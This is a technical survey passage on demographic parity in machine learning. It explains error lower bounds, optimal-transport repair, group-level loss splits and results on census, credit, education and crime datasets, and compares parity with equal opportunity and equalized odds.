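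They also prove that when noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal expected losses in both only if it has more information, or more bias or variance than the best possible predictor. They recommend correcting a finished model only if there is reason to believe its bias is already as low as it can be, because the correction effectively adds bias in one group.

Repair adds no records or variables, so it cannot reduce noise. It can reduce bias, as in the last row of the table above. The lender's original loss of 15% is all bias, since score and group together determine every label. Repair replaced it with an equal amount of bias in the other direction.

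### Parity sets a floor on errors

Even a lender that knew for certain who is qualified would have to make mistakes to satisfy parity, because the base rates are 60% and 30%. Zhao and Gordon proved that any classifier with equal positive rates in two groups satisfies

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |base rate of A − base rate of B|.

The proof has three steps.

1. In any group, let FA be the share of people whom the lender wrongly accepts and FR the share whom it wrongly refuses. The positive rate minus the base rate is FA − FR, because wrong acceptances add to the number accepted and wrong refusals subtract from it. The error rate is FA + FR. Since FA + FR can never be smaller than |FA − FR|, the error rate is at least the distance between the positive rate and the base rate.
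2. Parity gives both groups the same positive rate, q. The error rate in A is therefore at least |q − base rate of A|, and the error rate in B is at least |q − base rate of B|.
3. The distances from q to two fixed numbers cannot add up to less than the distance between those numbers. This is the triangle inequality, and it gives the result.

At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates. For the lender, the two error rates must sum to at least 30%, so one must be at least 15%. The repaired lender has an error rate of 15% in each group, so no other way of reaching full parity could lower the sum or the larger of the two rates, however good the data.

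The bound is tight, meaning that some classifiers reach it. Zhao and Gordon give an extreme case in which everyone in one group has a positive label and no one in the other does, so the base rates differ by 1. A lender that accepts everybody satisfies parity but is wrong about everyone in the second group and no one in the first, so the two groups' error rates also sum to 1. In the 2022 journal version, they also construct a randomised classifier that is as accurate as parity allows, assuming the developer already has the best unconstrained classifier for each group.

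They also extend the bound to more than two groups and compute it by linear programming. For example, when labels are yes-or-no and the groups' base rates are 20%, 30% and 60%, the common positive rate with the smallest total distance to all three is 30%. By the argument in the proof, the three error rates must then sum to at least 0.10 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.40.

### The floor does not decide who bears the errors

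With a perfect ranking, any common positive rate between 30% and 60% brings the sum of the two groups' error rates down to the theorem's lower bound. Accepting 60% of each group gives an error rate of 0% in A and 30% in B, and accepting 30% reverses these rates. The theorem limits only the sum, so it does not rule out a low error rate in either group alone.

Group sizes don't appear in the bound either. If 90% of applicants came from A, a lender that accepted 60% of each group would have an overall error rate of only 3%, with all the errors in B. Total repair would do worse. With these group sizes, it accepts 69% of each group, which lowers A's error rate from 15% to 9% but raises B's from 15% to 39%. The overall error rate falls from 15% to 12%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would conclude that repair had made the lender more accurate.

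The floor gets lower if the lender accepts some disparity. Zhao and Gordon show that

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ difference in base rates − gap in positive rates.

Geometric repair of the original lender, with groups of equal size, shows the effect.

| Repair λ | Positive rates in A and B | Gap | Error rate in each group | Sum of error rates | Floor on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
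| 0 | 75% and 15% | 60 points | 15% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 60% and 30% | 30 points | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 52.5% and 37.5% | 15 points | 7.5% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 45% and 45% | 0 points | 15% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The first half of the repair corrects the lender's badly placed threshold, making decisions more accurate for both groups. After that, each one-point reduction in the gap raises the sum of the error rates by one point.

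The same reasoning applies when developers repair the features and someone else builds the classifier. If a classifier uses only the repaired features, its gap in positive rates cannot exceed the total variation distance between the groups' repaired data. The two groups' error rates therefore sum to at least the difference in base rates minus that distance. After random repair with λ = 0.9, the distance is at most 0.1, so if the base rates are 30 points apart, the error rates of any classifier built on the repaired data sum to at least 0.20.

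When the base rates are equal, the floor is zero and parity need not increase losses. Even when they differ, the theorem does not rule out a repair that reduces losses, and many models start well above the floor. If a model is wrong about 40% of people in each group and the base rates differ by 30 points, its error rates sum to 0.80 and the floor is 0.30, so it has plenty of room to become more accurate in both groups while reaching parity. The lender had no such room because its error rates already summed to 0.30.

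### Numerical predictions

Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, extended the argument to predictions of quantities such as salaries. Here the error in group g is

ε_g = (E[|Ŷ − Y|^p | G = g])^(1/p),

where Ŷ is now a number and p is 1 or more. With p = 1 this is the mean absolute error, and with p = 2 it is the square root of the mean squared error. If the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, then

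ε_A + ε_B ≥ W_p(labels in A, labels in B).

The proof follows the same steps, with the Wasserstein distance between the groups' labels in place of the difference in base rates. The Wasserstein distance between a group's predictions and its labels is the smallest average distance over all ways of pairing them. Pairing each person's prediction with that person's own label gives an average distance of ε_g, so the Wasserstein distance is at most ε_g. Under parity, the distance between the two groups' predictions is zero, so by the triangle inequality the two groups' losses must sum to at least the distance between their labels.

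Under strong demographic parity, the two groups' mean absolute errors sum to at least the difference between their average labels. If recorded salaries average £40,000 in one group and £30,000 in the other, the errors sum to at least £10,000, so one group's mean absolute error must be £5,000 or more. This is true even if another model could predict every salary perfectly. The groups' mean squared errors sum to at least half the squared difference between their average labels.

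Real salaries are not perfectly predictable, and parity may be only approximate. Zhao therefore also gives a bound on excess error, meaning the error beyond the smallest achievable one, ε*_g:

excess in A + excess in B ≥ W_p(best predictions in A, best predictions in B) − 2(ε*_A + ε*_B) − ε,

where ε is the largest Wasserstein distance that the developer allows between the groups' predictions. Suppose the best predictions differ by £10,000 at every rank, the smallest achievable error is £2,000 in each group, and ε is £1,000. The excess errors then sum to at least £1,000. If the smallest achievable error were £3,000, the right-hand side would be negative and the bound would give no information. It is useful only when the labels are fairly predictable.

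Zhao's lower bound on the average error over the whole population is the smaller group's share multiplied by the Wasserstein distance. If the lower-paid group makes up 10% of the population, the £10,000 gap gives a bound of only £1,000. Zhao therefore recommends judging models by a balanced error rate, which weights the two groups' errors equally.

### Who pays under squared loss

The lower bounds don't determine how repair divides the added loss between the groups. For squared error, an exact formula gives this division if the repair starts from the best unconstrained prediction f, the expected label given a person's features and group.

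For two groups with population shares p_s and 1 − p_s, Chzhen and colleagues write the repaired prediction for a person in group s as p_s f + (1 − p_s) t. Here f is the person's original prediction, and t is the prediction for the person at the same rank in the other group.

1. Repair changes the person's prediction by (1 − p_s)(t − f).
2. Since f is the expected label, the errors Y − f average to zero among people with the same features and group. Changing the prediction by some amount therefore raises the expected squared error by exactly the square of that amount.
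3. The difference t − f is the gap between the groups at the person's rank. Its average square across the group is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the groups' predictions.

So

added loss in group s = (1 − p_s)² × W₂²(predictions in A, predictions in B).

The smaller a group is, the more its loss grows. If the groups make up 10% and 90% of the population, the factors are 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.1² = 0.01, so the minority's added loss is 81 times the majority's. With a pay gap of £10,000 at every rank, repair raises each minority prediction by £9,000 and lowers each majority prediction by £1,000.

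Multiplying by population shares gives an added error of 0.081 times the squared distance for the minority and 0.009 times for the majority. The minority is a tenth of the population but accounts for nine tenths of the total added error. The total, 0.09 times the squared distance, matches the added error from parity that Chzhen and colleagues and Le Gouic and colleagues derived independently.

Both factors are positive, so if the original model is the best possible and its predictions differ between the groups, repair raises the squared loss in both groups. Partial repair could reduce the lender's errors only because the lender's scores were not expected labels.

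The minority can have a larger prediction loss without its members being worse off. In the pay example, the prediction is less accurate because it is £9,000 above the recorded salary, and an employer who paid that amount would pay minority candidates more. This leaves open whether the recorded salary is the right standard.

A developer can divide the added error differently between the groups by changing the weights. *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) treats the weight on each group's loss as an input that need not match the group's population share. With equal weights, repair would move everyone in the example by £5,000. The minority's factor would fall from 0.81 to 0.25, and the majority's would rise from 0.01 to 0.25. The total added error over the population would be almost three times as large.

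Partial repair adds less loss than full repair, but the minority's added loss is still 81 times the majority's, because each group's added loss is proportional to the square of the fraction repaired. Chzhen and Schreuder limit unfairness to a fraction α of its original value, measuring it as the weighted average squared distance from the groups' predictions to their barycentre. The fraction repaired is then 1 − √α, so halving the unfairness adds only about 8.6% as much loss as removing it entirely.

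More training data would not remove this loss of accuracy. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that any method that meets the limit must have a squared distance from f of at least the larger of two quantities. The first is the ordinary estimation error, which shrinks in proportion to one over the number of records in their linear model, where the groups differ by a constant offset. The second, (1 − √α)² times the original unfairness, doesn't depend on the number of records.

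### When aligned data narrow the gap in error rates

Although repair can leave losses high, it can bring the groups' error rates closer together. Zhao and Gordon set out the conditions in their error decomposition theorem. For any single decision rule that applies to both groups,

|error rate in A − error rate in B| ≤ N_A + N_B + D + M.

N_g is the error rate of the best possible rule for group g, which equals the noise in that group's labels. D is the total variation distance between the two groups' data distributions. M is the share of people on whom the best rules for groups A and B disagree, measured in whichever group gives the smaller share.

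The proof first compares the rule with each group's best rule instead of with the labels, which changes each error rate by at most N_g. It then measures how often the rule disagrees with one of those best rules on the other group's data, which changes the disagreement rate by at most D. Finally, it replaces that best rule with the other group's, which changes the disagreement rate by at most M.

Total repair of the data makes D zero. If the labels are also nearly noiseless and the same features imply the same decision in both groups, every classifier built on the repaired data has nearly equal error rates in the two groups. This advantage of aligned data holds without any constraint on the classifier's errors.

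For the lender, the noise is zero. Before repair, D is 0.6 and M is 0.3, so the theorem limits the difference in error rates to 90 percentage points. After repair, D is zero and the limit falls to 30 points. The remaining 30 points come from applicants with repaired scores between −0.15 and 0.15. In that range, all applicants in A are qualified and all applicants in B are unqualified. A threshold of 0 is in the middle of the range and gives both groups an error rate of 15%. If the lender raised the threshold to 0.15, it would reject everyone in the range, and the error rates would be 30% in A and 0% in B.

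The theorem's guarantee cannot be tighter than the difference in base rates. The steps that bound the difference in error rates also bound the difference in base rates by the same four terms, so the sum of those terms is at least as large as the base-rate gap. This remains true when the data are aligned. If D is zero and the base rates are far apart, either the labels must be noisy or the best rules must disagree. Alignment can therefore guarantee nearly equal error rates only when the base rates are nearly equal, which is also when the lower bound on the errors is close to zero.

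Zhao proved a similar result for numerical predictions that satisfy individual fairness, meaning that two people's predictions never differ by more than ρ times the distance between their features. For such predictions, the groups' mean absolute errors differ by at most √(ρ² + 1) times the Wasserstein-1 distance between the groups' joint distributions of features and labels. Because that distance includes the labels, it is at least as large as the difference between the groups' average labels, even when repair has made the groups' feature distributions identical.

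## What happened to group losses when parity was enforced on real data?

Enforcing parity on real data has sometimes left the error flat and sometimes raised it sharply. The results are hard to compare because the methods differ and many papers report only the overall error. Of four experiments on census, education, banking and crime data, only two report enough figures to calculate each group's error.

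### Income prediction: errors rose for men and women

Zhao and Gordon used Adult, a standard dataset from the 1994 US census, to test their lower bound on group errors. The task is to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. They trained on 30,162 people and tested on 15,060. In these data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn that much, so the base rates differ by 19.7 percentage points. Men make up 67.3% of the sample.

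Zhao and Gordon used adversarial debiasing, which does not involve optimal transport. A neural network turns each person's record into a list of 100 numbers and predicts income from the list. A second, smaller network predicts the person's gender from the same list. The first network is trained both to predict income well and to make the second network predict gender badly, and a coefficient ρ sets the weight of the second goal. As with repaired features, a list that contained no information about gender would guarantee strong demographic parity, but the second network can miss differences, so parity is only approximate. They measured parity for the final yes-or-no predictions, not at every threshold.

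The published results give the sum of the two groups' error rates and the difference between them. The higher rate is half the sum plus half the difference, and the lower rate is half the sum minus half the difference. The higher rate must be the men's, because otherwise the original network's overall error would be about 12% instead of 15.7%.

| Strength of debiasing (ρ) | Gap in positive rates | Men's error | Women's error | Overall error |
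|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 19.5% | 8.0% | 15.7% |
| 0.1 | 19.0 points | 19.7% | 8.1% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 11.3 points | 19.6% | 9.0% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 20.0% | 9.5% | 16.6% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 23.6% | 12.4% | 20.1% |

Between the first row and the last, the sum of the error rates rose from 0.275 to 0.360. Men's error rate rose by 4.1 points and women's by 4.4. The difference between the two rates barely changed, from 11.5 points to 11.2. Zhao and Gordon attribute this to noise in the data and to differences between the best prediction rules for men and for women, two of the terms in their upper bound on that difference.

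At the strongest setting, the network misclassified 12.4% of women, more than the 11.3% that would be misclassified by a rule predicting a low income for every woman.

Most of the added error came after the network had almost reached parity. Raising ρ from 0 to 5 closed 15.7 points of the gap and added 2 points to the sum of the error rates. Raising it from 5 to 50 closed another 0.4 points and added 6.5. The lower bound rose by only 0.4 points in that last step, from 0.165 to 0.169, so it cannot explain the added error. More likely, removing the last traces of gender at ρ = 50 also removed information about income.

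Up to ρ = 5, error rates rose slightly, by about 1.5 percentage points for women and 0.5 for men. The test set contains roughly 4,900 women, so sampling alone would typically shift their error rate by about 0.4 points. Zhao and Gordon give a single figure for each setting, so the table does not show how much the results would vary if they retrained the networks.

### Law students' grades: parity at almost no cost

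Zhao ran a similar experiment on numerical predictions, using data on 1,823 law students to predict their undergraduate grade average, with gender as the group. The two groups make up 45% and 55% of the students. Zhao held out a fifth of the students for testing, trained each version of the network five times and reported averages.

The method again trains two networks against each other, but the second estimates the Wasserstein-1 distance between the groups' internal representations, and the first learns to reduce it. Training also uses the balanced error rate that Zhao recommends.

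Zhao measured disparity with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the groups' positive rates at any threshold, which makes it a direct test of strong demographic parity. The ordinary network had a distance of 0.296, so at some threshold one group's positive rate was almost 30 percentage points higher than the other's. Under the strongest setting, the distance fell to 0.048.

The sum of the two groups' errors was 0.069 at both ends, but the difference between them narrowed from 0.011 to 0.006. If the same group had the larger error in every run, its error fell from 0.040 to about 0.0375, and the other group's rose by about the same amount, from 0.029 to about 0.0315.

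At a moderate setting both groups did better. The sum of the errors fell to 0.059 while the difference stayed at 0.011, which implies errors of 0.035 and 0.024. Zhao suggests that parity was not the cause. The method caps the size of the networks' weights to estimate the distance, and such a cap often makes a network generalise better. Chance may also have helped, because the ordinary network's summed error varied by about 0.011 from run to run, as much as the improvement.

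The test set had about 365 students, so these figures are weak evidence. They suggest that the original gap in predicted grades did little to help predict actual grades, since removing most of it did not make the network less accurate overall. On Adult, by contrast, the gap in predictions reflected a real gap in recorded incomes.

### Repairing census records with optimal transport

Del Barrio and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the repair described earlier. They also used Adult, but reported error only for men and women together. They set aside 2,500 of 29,825 records for testing and trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Both models used five numerical features: age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. The researchers then repaired the features of the test sample and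 ran the models on it without retraining them.

The researchers measured parity by the disparate impact ratio, which is women's positive rate divided by men's. Before repair, both models made positive predictions for women about half as often as for men. The researchers compared the three versions of repair described earlier: one feature at a time, whole records with a single averaged record for each person, and whole records with weighted copies (total repair).

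| Repair of the test data | Logistic regression: error | Logistic regression: ratio | Random forest: error | Random forest: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.64% | 0.50 | 16.80% | 0.48 |
| Each feature separately | 21.32% | 0.94 | 21.52% | 1.09 |
| Whole records, one averaged record each | 21.80% | 0.94 | 22.72% | 1.10 |
| Whole records, weighted copies (total repair) | 20.77% | 1.00 | 20.45% | 1.00 |

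Total repair was the fairest of the three by this measure and the most accurate. It added 0.13 percentage points of error to the logistic regression, or about three more errors per 2,500 people, which is too few to distinguish from chance. It added 3.65 points to the random forest, or about 91 more errors.

The ratio of exactly 1 applies to the test sample, because the researchers calculated the repair from the same people. Their 95% confidence interval for the logistic regression is 0.905 to 1.095.

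The forest probably lost more accuracy than the logistic regression because it started further above the baseline. About a quarter of the people in Adult have the higher income, so predicting a low income for everyone would be wrong about 25% of the time. The forest beat that rule by about 8 points before repair and about 4 afterwards, while the logistic regression beat it by only about 4 points before repair. The forest may also have lost accuracy because its trees split each feature at sharp thresholds learned from unrepaired data, and repair moved some records across them. Retraining on repaired data might have recovered some of the loss, but the experiment did not include retraining.

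The logistic regression's overall error barely changed, but the error rates for men and women may still have changed. If men's error rate had fallen by 1 point and women's had risen by about 2.5 points, the overall error would have changed by the same small amount.

### Four datasets with overall error only

Jiang and colleagues compared several ways of reaching strong demographic parity on four public datasets:

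- Adult, with four groups defined by race and gender.
- German Credit, with 1,000 loan applicants in two age groups.
- Bank Marketing, the term-deposit data from earlier, with five age groups.
- Communities & Crime, with 1,994 US communities in eight groups. The researchers formed the groups by splitting the communities at the median for each of four racial categories.

The experiments started from an ordinary logistic regression and used two main methods. Quantile matching repairs finished scores based on their ranks. The training penalty adds a term to the model's objective that grows with the distance between each group's scores and the barycentre.

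The table gives the overall error at a threshold of 0.5, with the disparity in brackets. Disparity is the gap between each group's positive rate and the population's, averaged over 100 thresholds and summed over the groups, so it tends to be larger for datasets with more groups.

| Dataset | No adjustment | Quantile matching | Training penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14.2% (0.426) | 17.4% (0.017) | 19.9% (0.022) |
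| German Credit | 24.8% (0.102) | 25.8% (0.023) | 30.6% (0.003) |
| Bank Marketing | 9.4% (0.134) | 10.0% (0.020) | 11.4% (0.015) |
| Communities & Crime | 11.6% (1.402) | 32.1% (0.133) | 31.3% (0.008) |

Both methods removed most of the disparity and raised the error at a threshold of 0.5 on every dataset. Quantile matching raised the error by 1 point or less on German Credit and Bank Marketing, 3.2 points on Adult and 20.5 points on Communities & Crime.

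On the crime data, the penalised model seems to have labelled almost every community low-crime. The task is to identify communities whose crime rate is above the 70th percentile, so about 30% qualify, and a rule that called every community low-crime would be wrong about 30% of the time. The penalised model was wrong 31.3% of the time and had no gap in positive rates at a threshold of 0.5. Its error averaged over all 100 thresholds was 31.5%, as one would expect if nearly every score were close to zero and almost any threshold rejected every community. Jiang and colleagues do not describe the result this way, but the figures are hard to explain otherwise.

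Three methods also appear to have given every applicant in German Credit the same decision, since all three ended with an error of exactly 30.6% and no gap in positive rates at the 0.5 threshold.

A model that gives everyone the same score satisfies strong demographic parity perfectly, but its predictions are useless for every group. If it rejects everyone, each group's error rate equals its base rate, so error rates differ between groups as much as base rates do. Tuning a model for parity alone risks this outcome. Jiang and colleagues chose their methods' settings by the lowest disparity between pairs of groups, which favours such models.

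Because strong parity concerns every threshold, the preferred measure of accuracy is the error averaged over thresholds. That average can improve while actual decisions get worse. On Bank Marketing, a version of the penalty that does not use age as a feature lowered the average error from 13.8% to 13.1% but raised the error at a threshold of 0.5 from 9.4% to 11.4%. Few customers subscribe, so low thresholds normally accept many people who won't subscribe. Pushing the scores toward zero avoids those mistakes without making the model better at finding subscribers.

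### Newer methods for computing barycentres

Repairing many features at once is harder than repairing a single score, and recent work has made it faster and more flexible.

Montesuma, Bendou and Gartrell (2025), in *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation*, compute barycentres from small random batches of data instead of the full dataset. Their method can also take labels into account when it pairs records. It measures the distance between two people as

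√(‖x − x′‖² + β‖y − y′‖²),

where x stands for the features, y for the label, and β sets how much a difference in labels counts. With β at zero the method pairs people by features alone. With a larger β it prefers to pair people who have the same label.

On five benchmarks from computer vision, neuroscience and chemical engineering, barycentres that used labels did consistently better than those that did not. The benchmarks tested domain adaptation, which uses labelled data from some sources to make predictions about a new one. They did not compare error rates between groups of people, so the result does not show that repair with labels would lower group losses.

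Joint repair would probably also bring limited gains where base rates differ. The lender from earlier has 600 qualified people in group A and 300 in group B. Any one-to-one pairing of the groups must match at least 300 qualified people in A with unqualified people in B, and pairing by rank already achieves that minimum. The joint barycentre gives each of those pairs a label halfway between qualified and unqualified, which changes the labels instead of predicting them better. A lender also doesn't know a new applicant's label, so it could use joint repair to prepare training data but not to adjust an application as it arrives.

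In *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching*, Montesuma (2026) trained one network that can produce the barycentre for any choice of group weights. Earlier methods generally had to solve the problem again for each choice. The network could help developers compare many weightings for repair with little extra computation, which matters because the weights determine how the added error is split between a large group and a small one. It had the best average rank among 15 methods on ten domain-adaptation benchmarks. This is evidence that it computes good barycentres, but it doesn't show that predictions stay accurate for each group after repair.

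### What decides the size of the effect

The difference in base rates matters more as models become more accurate. On Adult, full parity requires the two groups' error rates to sum to at least 0.197. The ordinary network's error rates already summed to 0.275, so this bound alone did not force them to rise. If a network were accurate enough to bring the sum down to 0.10, full parity would raise it to at least 0.197, nearly double.

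Models that are more accurate before repair also have more accuracy to lose. Del Barrio and colleagues' random forest was 3.8 points more accurate than their logistic regression before repair and only 0.3 points more accurate after it. Zhao makes the related argument that a model that can use group membership is usually more accurate without a parity constraint, so parity takes more accuracy away from it. A poor model can have room to improve, as the lender did in the first half of its repair, but a small measured loss may also mean that the model predicted little to begin with.

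The smaller a group is, the less a rise in its error changes the overall error. On Bank Marketing, quantile matching raised the overall error by 0.6 points. Each of the five age groups contains about a fifth of the customers, so that increase could come from a 3-point rise in one group and no change in the others.

The strength of enforcement often matters most, although its effect is not always smooth. Del Barrio and colleagues also tested partial repair, looking for the smallest amount that brought the confidence interval for the ratio up to 0.8, the level in the four-fifths rule. For the logistic regression, random repair reached that level at λ = 0.3 with an error of 20.68%, and geometric repair reached it at λ = 0.55 with an error of 21.36%. For the random forest, both reached it at λ = 0.5, with errors of 19.27% for random repair and 20.76% for geometric repair.

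Random repair avoided about a third of the error that total repair added in the forest. Geometric repair had higher error than total repair in both models. The formulas in which partial repair always adds less error than total repair assume that the repair starts from the best possible predictions. Here the researchers changed people's features and then classified them with a fixed, imperfect model, which could do worse on a half-repaired record than on the same record unrepaired or fully repaired.

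## How does demographic parity interact with equal opportunity and other error-based criteria?

Total repair halves the lender's gap in true positive rates and reverses it in group B's favour. The rate falls from 100% to 75% in group A and rises from 50% to 100% in group B. The gap in false positive rates also reverses, with the rate falling from 37.5% to 0% in A and rising from 0% to 21% in B.

Both gaps survive because of the identity from the first section:

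positive rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Because the two groups have different base rates, 60% and 30%, equal positive rates usually require their true or false positive rates to differ.

### Parity and equalized odds

There is one exception. Suppose the lender satisfies equalized odds, with the same true positive rate T and the same false positive rate F in both groups. Subtracting the identity for B from the identity for A gives

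gap in positive rates = (base rate of A − base rate of B) × (T − F).

Demographic parity makes the left side zero. Since the base rates differ, T must equal F. The lender then accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often, so its decisions are no more useful than a lottery, like the coin toss in the first section.

The equation also shows that when the two criteria hold only approximately, they conflict most if base rates are far apart and predictions are good. Suppose base rates differ by 30 points and a lender accepts 90% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in each group. The gap in positive rates is then 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 points. To reduce it to 5 points under equalized odds, the lender could let T exceed F by no more than about 17 points. If base rates differed by only 13 points and T exceeded F by only 34 points, the gap would be about 4 points.

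### Parity and equal opportunity

Equal opportunity allows false positive rates to differ between groups, so it can hold alongside demographic parity. For example, the lender could accept the top 600 people from each group by applying a threshold of −0.15 to the repaired scores. Every qualified person would then get a loan, but B's error rate would be 30%, the same as if the lender refused everyone in B.

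No policy that meets both criteria does better for B. With a common true positive rate T, equal positive rates require

0.3T + 0.7F_B = 0.6T + 0.4F_A, so 0.7F_B = 0.3T + 0.4F_A.

B's error rate is 0.3(1 − T) + 0.7F_B. Substituting the second equation gives 0.3 + 0.4F_A, which is at least 30% for any T. T cancels because A's base rate is twice B's. For other base rates, the error rate in the group with the lower base rate is at least the smaller of that base rate and the gap between the two base rates.

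The table compares five policies for the lender, with A first and B second.

| Policy | Positive rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 75% and 15% | 100% and 50% | 37.5% and 0% | 15% and 15% |
| Total repair | 45% and 45% | 75% and 100% | 0% and 21% | 15% and 15% |
| Top 60% of each group | 60% and 60% | 100% and 100% | 0% and 43% | 0% and 30% |
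| Top 30% of each group | 30% and 30% | 50% and 100% | 0% and 0% | 30% and 0% |
| Top 60% of A, top 30% of B | 60% and 30% | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |

### The case for conditioning on the label

Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out the lender in the last row of the table, which predicts every label correctly and can hardly be called discriminatory. They also object that parity does not constrain which members of a group the lender accepts, as discussed in the first section.

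Kwegyir-Aggrey, Santorella and Brown (2021), in *Everything is Relative*, describe a fictitious college that admits a quarter of the applicants from each of two schools. It gives every private-school applicant a 25% chance of admission, whatever their record, but admits the top quarter of public-school applicants by grades. The college passes the four-fifths test because its admission rates are equal. An auditor would detect the difference by applying strong demographic parity to each applicant's probability of admission, which is always 25% for the private school and either 0% or 100% for the public school. Applying it to scores instead would miss the difference if the college gave private-school applicants random scores with the same distribution as the public school's.

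Hardt and colleagues' remedy changes the decision thresholds without retraining the model. Using labelled data, the developer computes each group's true and false positive rates at every threshold. For equal opportunity, the developer then chooses the thresholds that minimize expected loss while giving every group the same true positive rate. For the lender, these thresholds are 0.15 in A and −0.15 in B, as shown in the error-free last row.

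Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because true and false positive rates must both match across groups, and one threshold per group is usually not enough. The lender can instead use two thresholds in a group, accepting everyone above the higher one, refusing everyone below the lower one, and accepting people in between with a fixed probability. Randomising can make a group's decisions less accurate, but never more accurate than its ROC curve allows. Every group therefore ends up with decisions no better than those the lender can make for the group it predicts worst.

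Hardt and colleagues also prove that if the score is the expected label given a person's features and group, the best classifier that satisfies equal opportunity or equalized odds needs only the score and the group, so this adjustment loses nothing.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" compares the criteria on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers. Its hypothetical lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default, so a default costs the lender about 4.6 times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid. The figures below are shares of the profit the lender could earn if it chose each group's threshold freely.

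| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, Black borrowers who would not default had a much harder time getting a loan than others who would not default. Demographic parity reversed this, as it does for the lender in the running example.

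The profit figures are illustrations, not estimates of what the criteria would cost a real bank. Hardt and colleagues counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account, because this definition makes the differences between the criteria clearer. At the cut-off commonly used for prime loans, 18% of people default by that measure, but only about 2% default on an individual new loan.

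Hardt and colleagues also show a limit that affects every criterion computed from labels, groups and scores alone. They construct two scenarios in which labels, groups and scores have exactly the same joint distribution. In one, the most accurate score adds a bonus for group membership, or for a stand-in such as the language someone speaks at home, to a relevant feature such as a driving record. In the other, the most accurate score is a person's wealth, which directly determines repayment and happens to differ between groups. Many people would call the first score profiling and the second legitimate. Because the joint distributions are the same, equalized odds therefore requires the same correction in both.

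### Aligning people who have the same label

Repair can also compare people with the same label. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, adapted the adversarial method that Zhao and Gordon used on census data. They used two adversary networks to predict a person's group from the list of numbers that represents the record, one for people with positive labels and one for people with negative labels.

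Suppose two adversaries try to guess a person's group from a learned representation, one for qualified people and one for unqualified people. If neither can do so, the representation has the same distribution in groups A and B among qualified people, and also among unqualified people. Any classifier built on it then satisfies equalized odds. The classifier's gap in positive rates equals the base-rate gap times the difference between its true and false positive rates, so it can't exceed the base-rate gap. Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on the two groups' errors also falls to zero, because a perfect classifier is no longer ruled out.

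This approach can bring accuracy parity within reach as well. Under equalized odds,

gap in error rates = base-rate gap × |false positive rate − false negative rate|,

where the false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate. If base rates are 30 points apart and the lender wrongly accepts 10% of unqualified people and wrongly refuses 20% of qualified ones, the groups' error rates differ by 3 points. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the first network to minimise the sum of the false positive and false negative rates in place of the ordinary error rate. When that sum is small, the difference between the two rates must be small too.

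They tested the method on Adult, the census income data from the previous section. Every other method left a gap of about 12 points between men's and women's error rates. At the strongest setting, theirs reduced the gap almost to zero, but the sum of the two error rates went up. Men's error rate started higher, so women's must have risen by at least 6 points. The cause is probably the training objective, which gives mistakes about the higher-income group, only about a quarter of the people in Adult, as much total weight as mistakes about everyone else.

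The method did better on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants used to predict who will reoffend within two years. The labels are almost evenly split, with base rates of 40% for white defendants and 53% for Black defendants. All the methods lost accuracy as the constraint tightened, but this one lost the least while narrowing the gaps in error rates and in true and false positive rates.

### True and false positive rates at every threshold

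Equal opportunity, like ordinary demographic parity, can hold at one threshold and fail at another. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022) extend strong parity to error rates in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*. They take the gap between two groups in a chosen rate, such as the true positive rate, and average it over all thresholds from 0 to 1. They call a model distributionally fair for that rate if the average gap is zero.

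Geometric repair can reduce the gap if λ, the fraction of the repair applied, is chosen to suit the rate in question. Each score changes linearly with λ, and people keep their order within their group, so the difference in score between qualified people at the same rank in A and B is also linear in λ. The average absolute difference is therefore convex in λ, and a one-dimensional search using labelled data finds the best value.

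For the lender, λ = 0.75 is the best setting by average score gap. The scores of qualified people at the same rank in A and B differ by 0.45 on average before repair, by 0.15 after total repair, and by 0.075 at λ = 0.75. The average gaps for unqualified people are the same. But a small average gap does not guarantee a small gap at the threshold in use. At a threshold of 0, λ = 0.75 leaves true positive rates of 87.5% and 100%, whereas λ = 0.5 makes them equal.

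Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues ran the method on two census datasets to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They compared racial groups in one and men and women in the other. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random person with a positive label above a random person with a negative one.

| Groups | Repair | Average gap in true positive rates | Largest gap in true positive rates | Average equalized-odds gap | AUC |
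|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | None | 0.219 | 0.430 | 0.142 | 0.834 |
| Race | Partial, best λ | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.021 | 0.816 |
| Race | Total | 0.028 | 0.129 | 0.049 | 0.800 |
| Sex | None | 0.065 | 0.114 | 0.035 | 0.884 |
| Sex | Partial, best λ | 0.014 | 0.042 | 0.032 | 0.882 |
| Sex | Total | 0.052 | 0.104 | 0.047 | 0.878 |

In the data on race, the best λ was about 0.73 for true positive rates and 0.75 for equalized odds. Total repair removed almost as much of the average gap in true positive rates, with a difference (0.025 versus 0.028) well within the variation between runs. In the data on sex, total repair barely narrowed the gap in true positive rates and widened the equalized-odds gap from 0.035 to 0.047. Equalising scores can move error rates further apart when they are already close.

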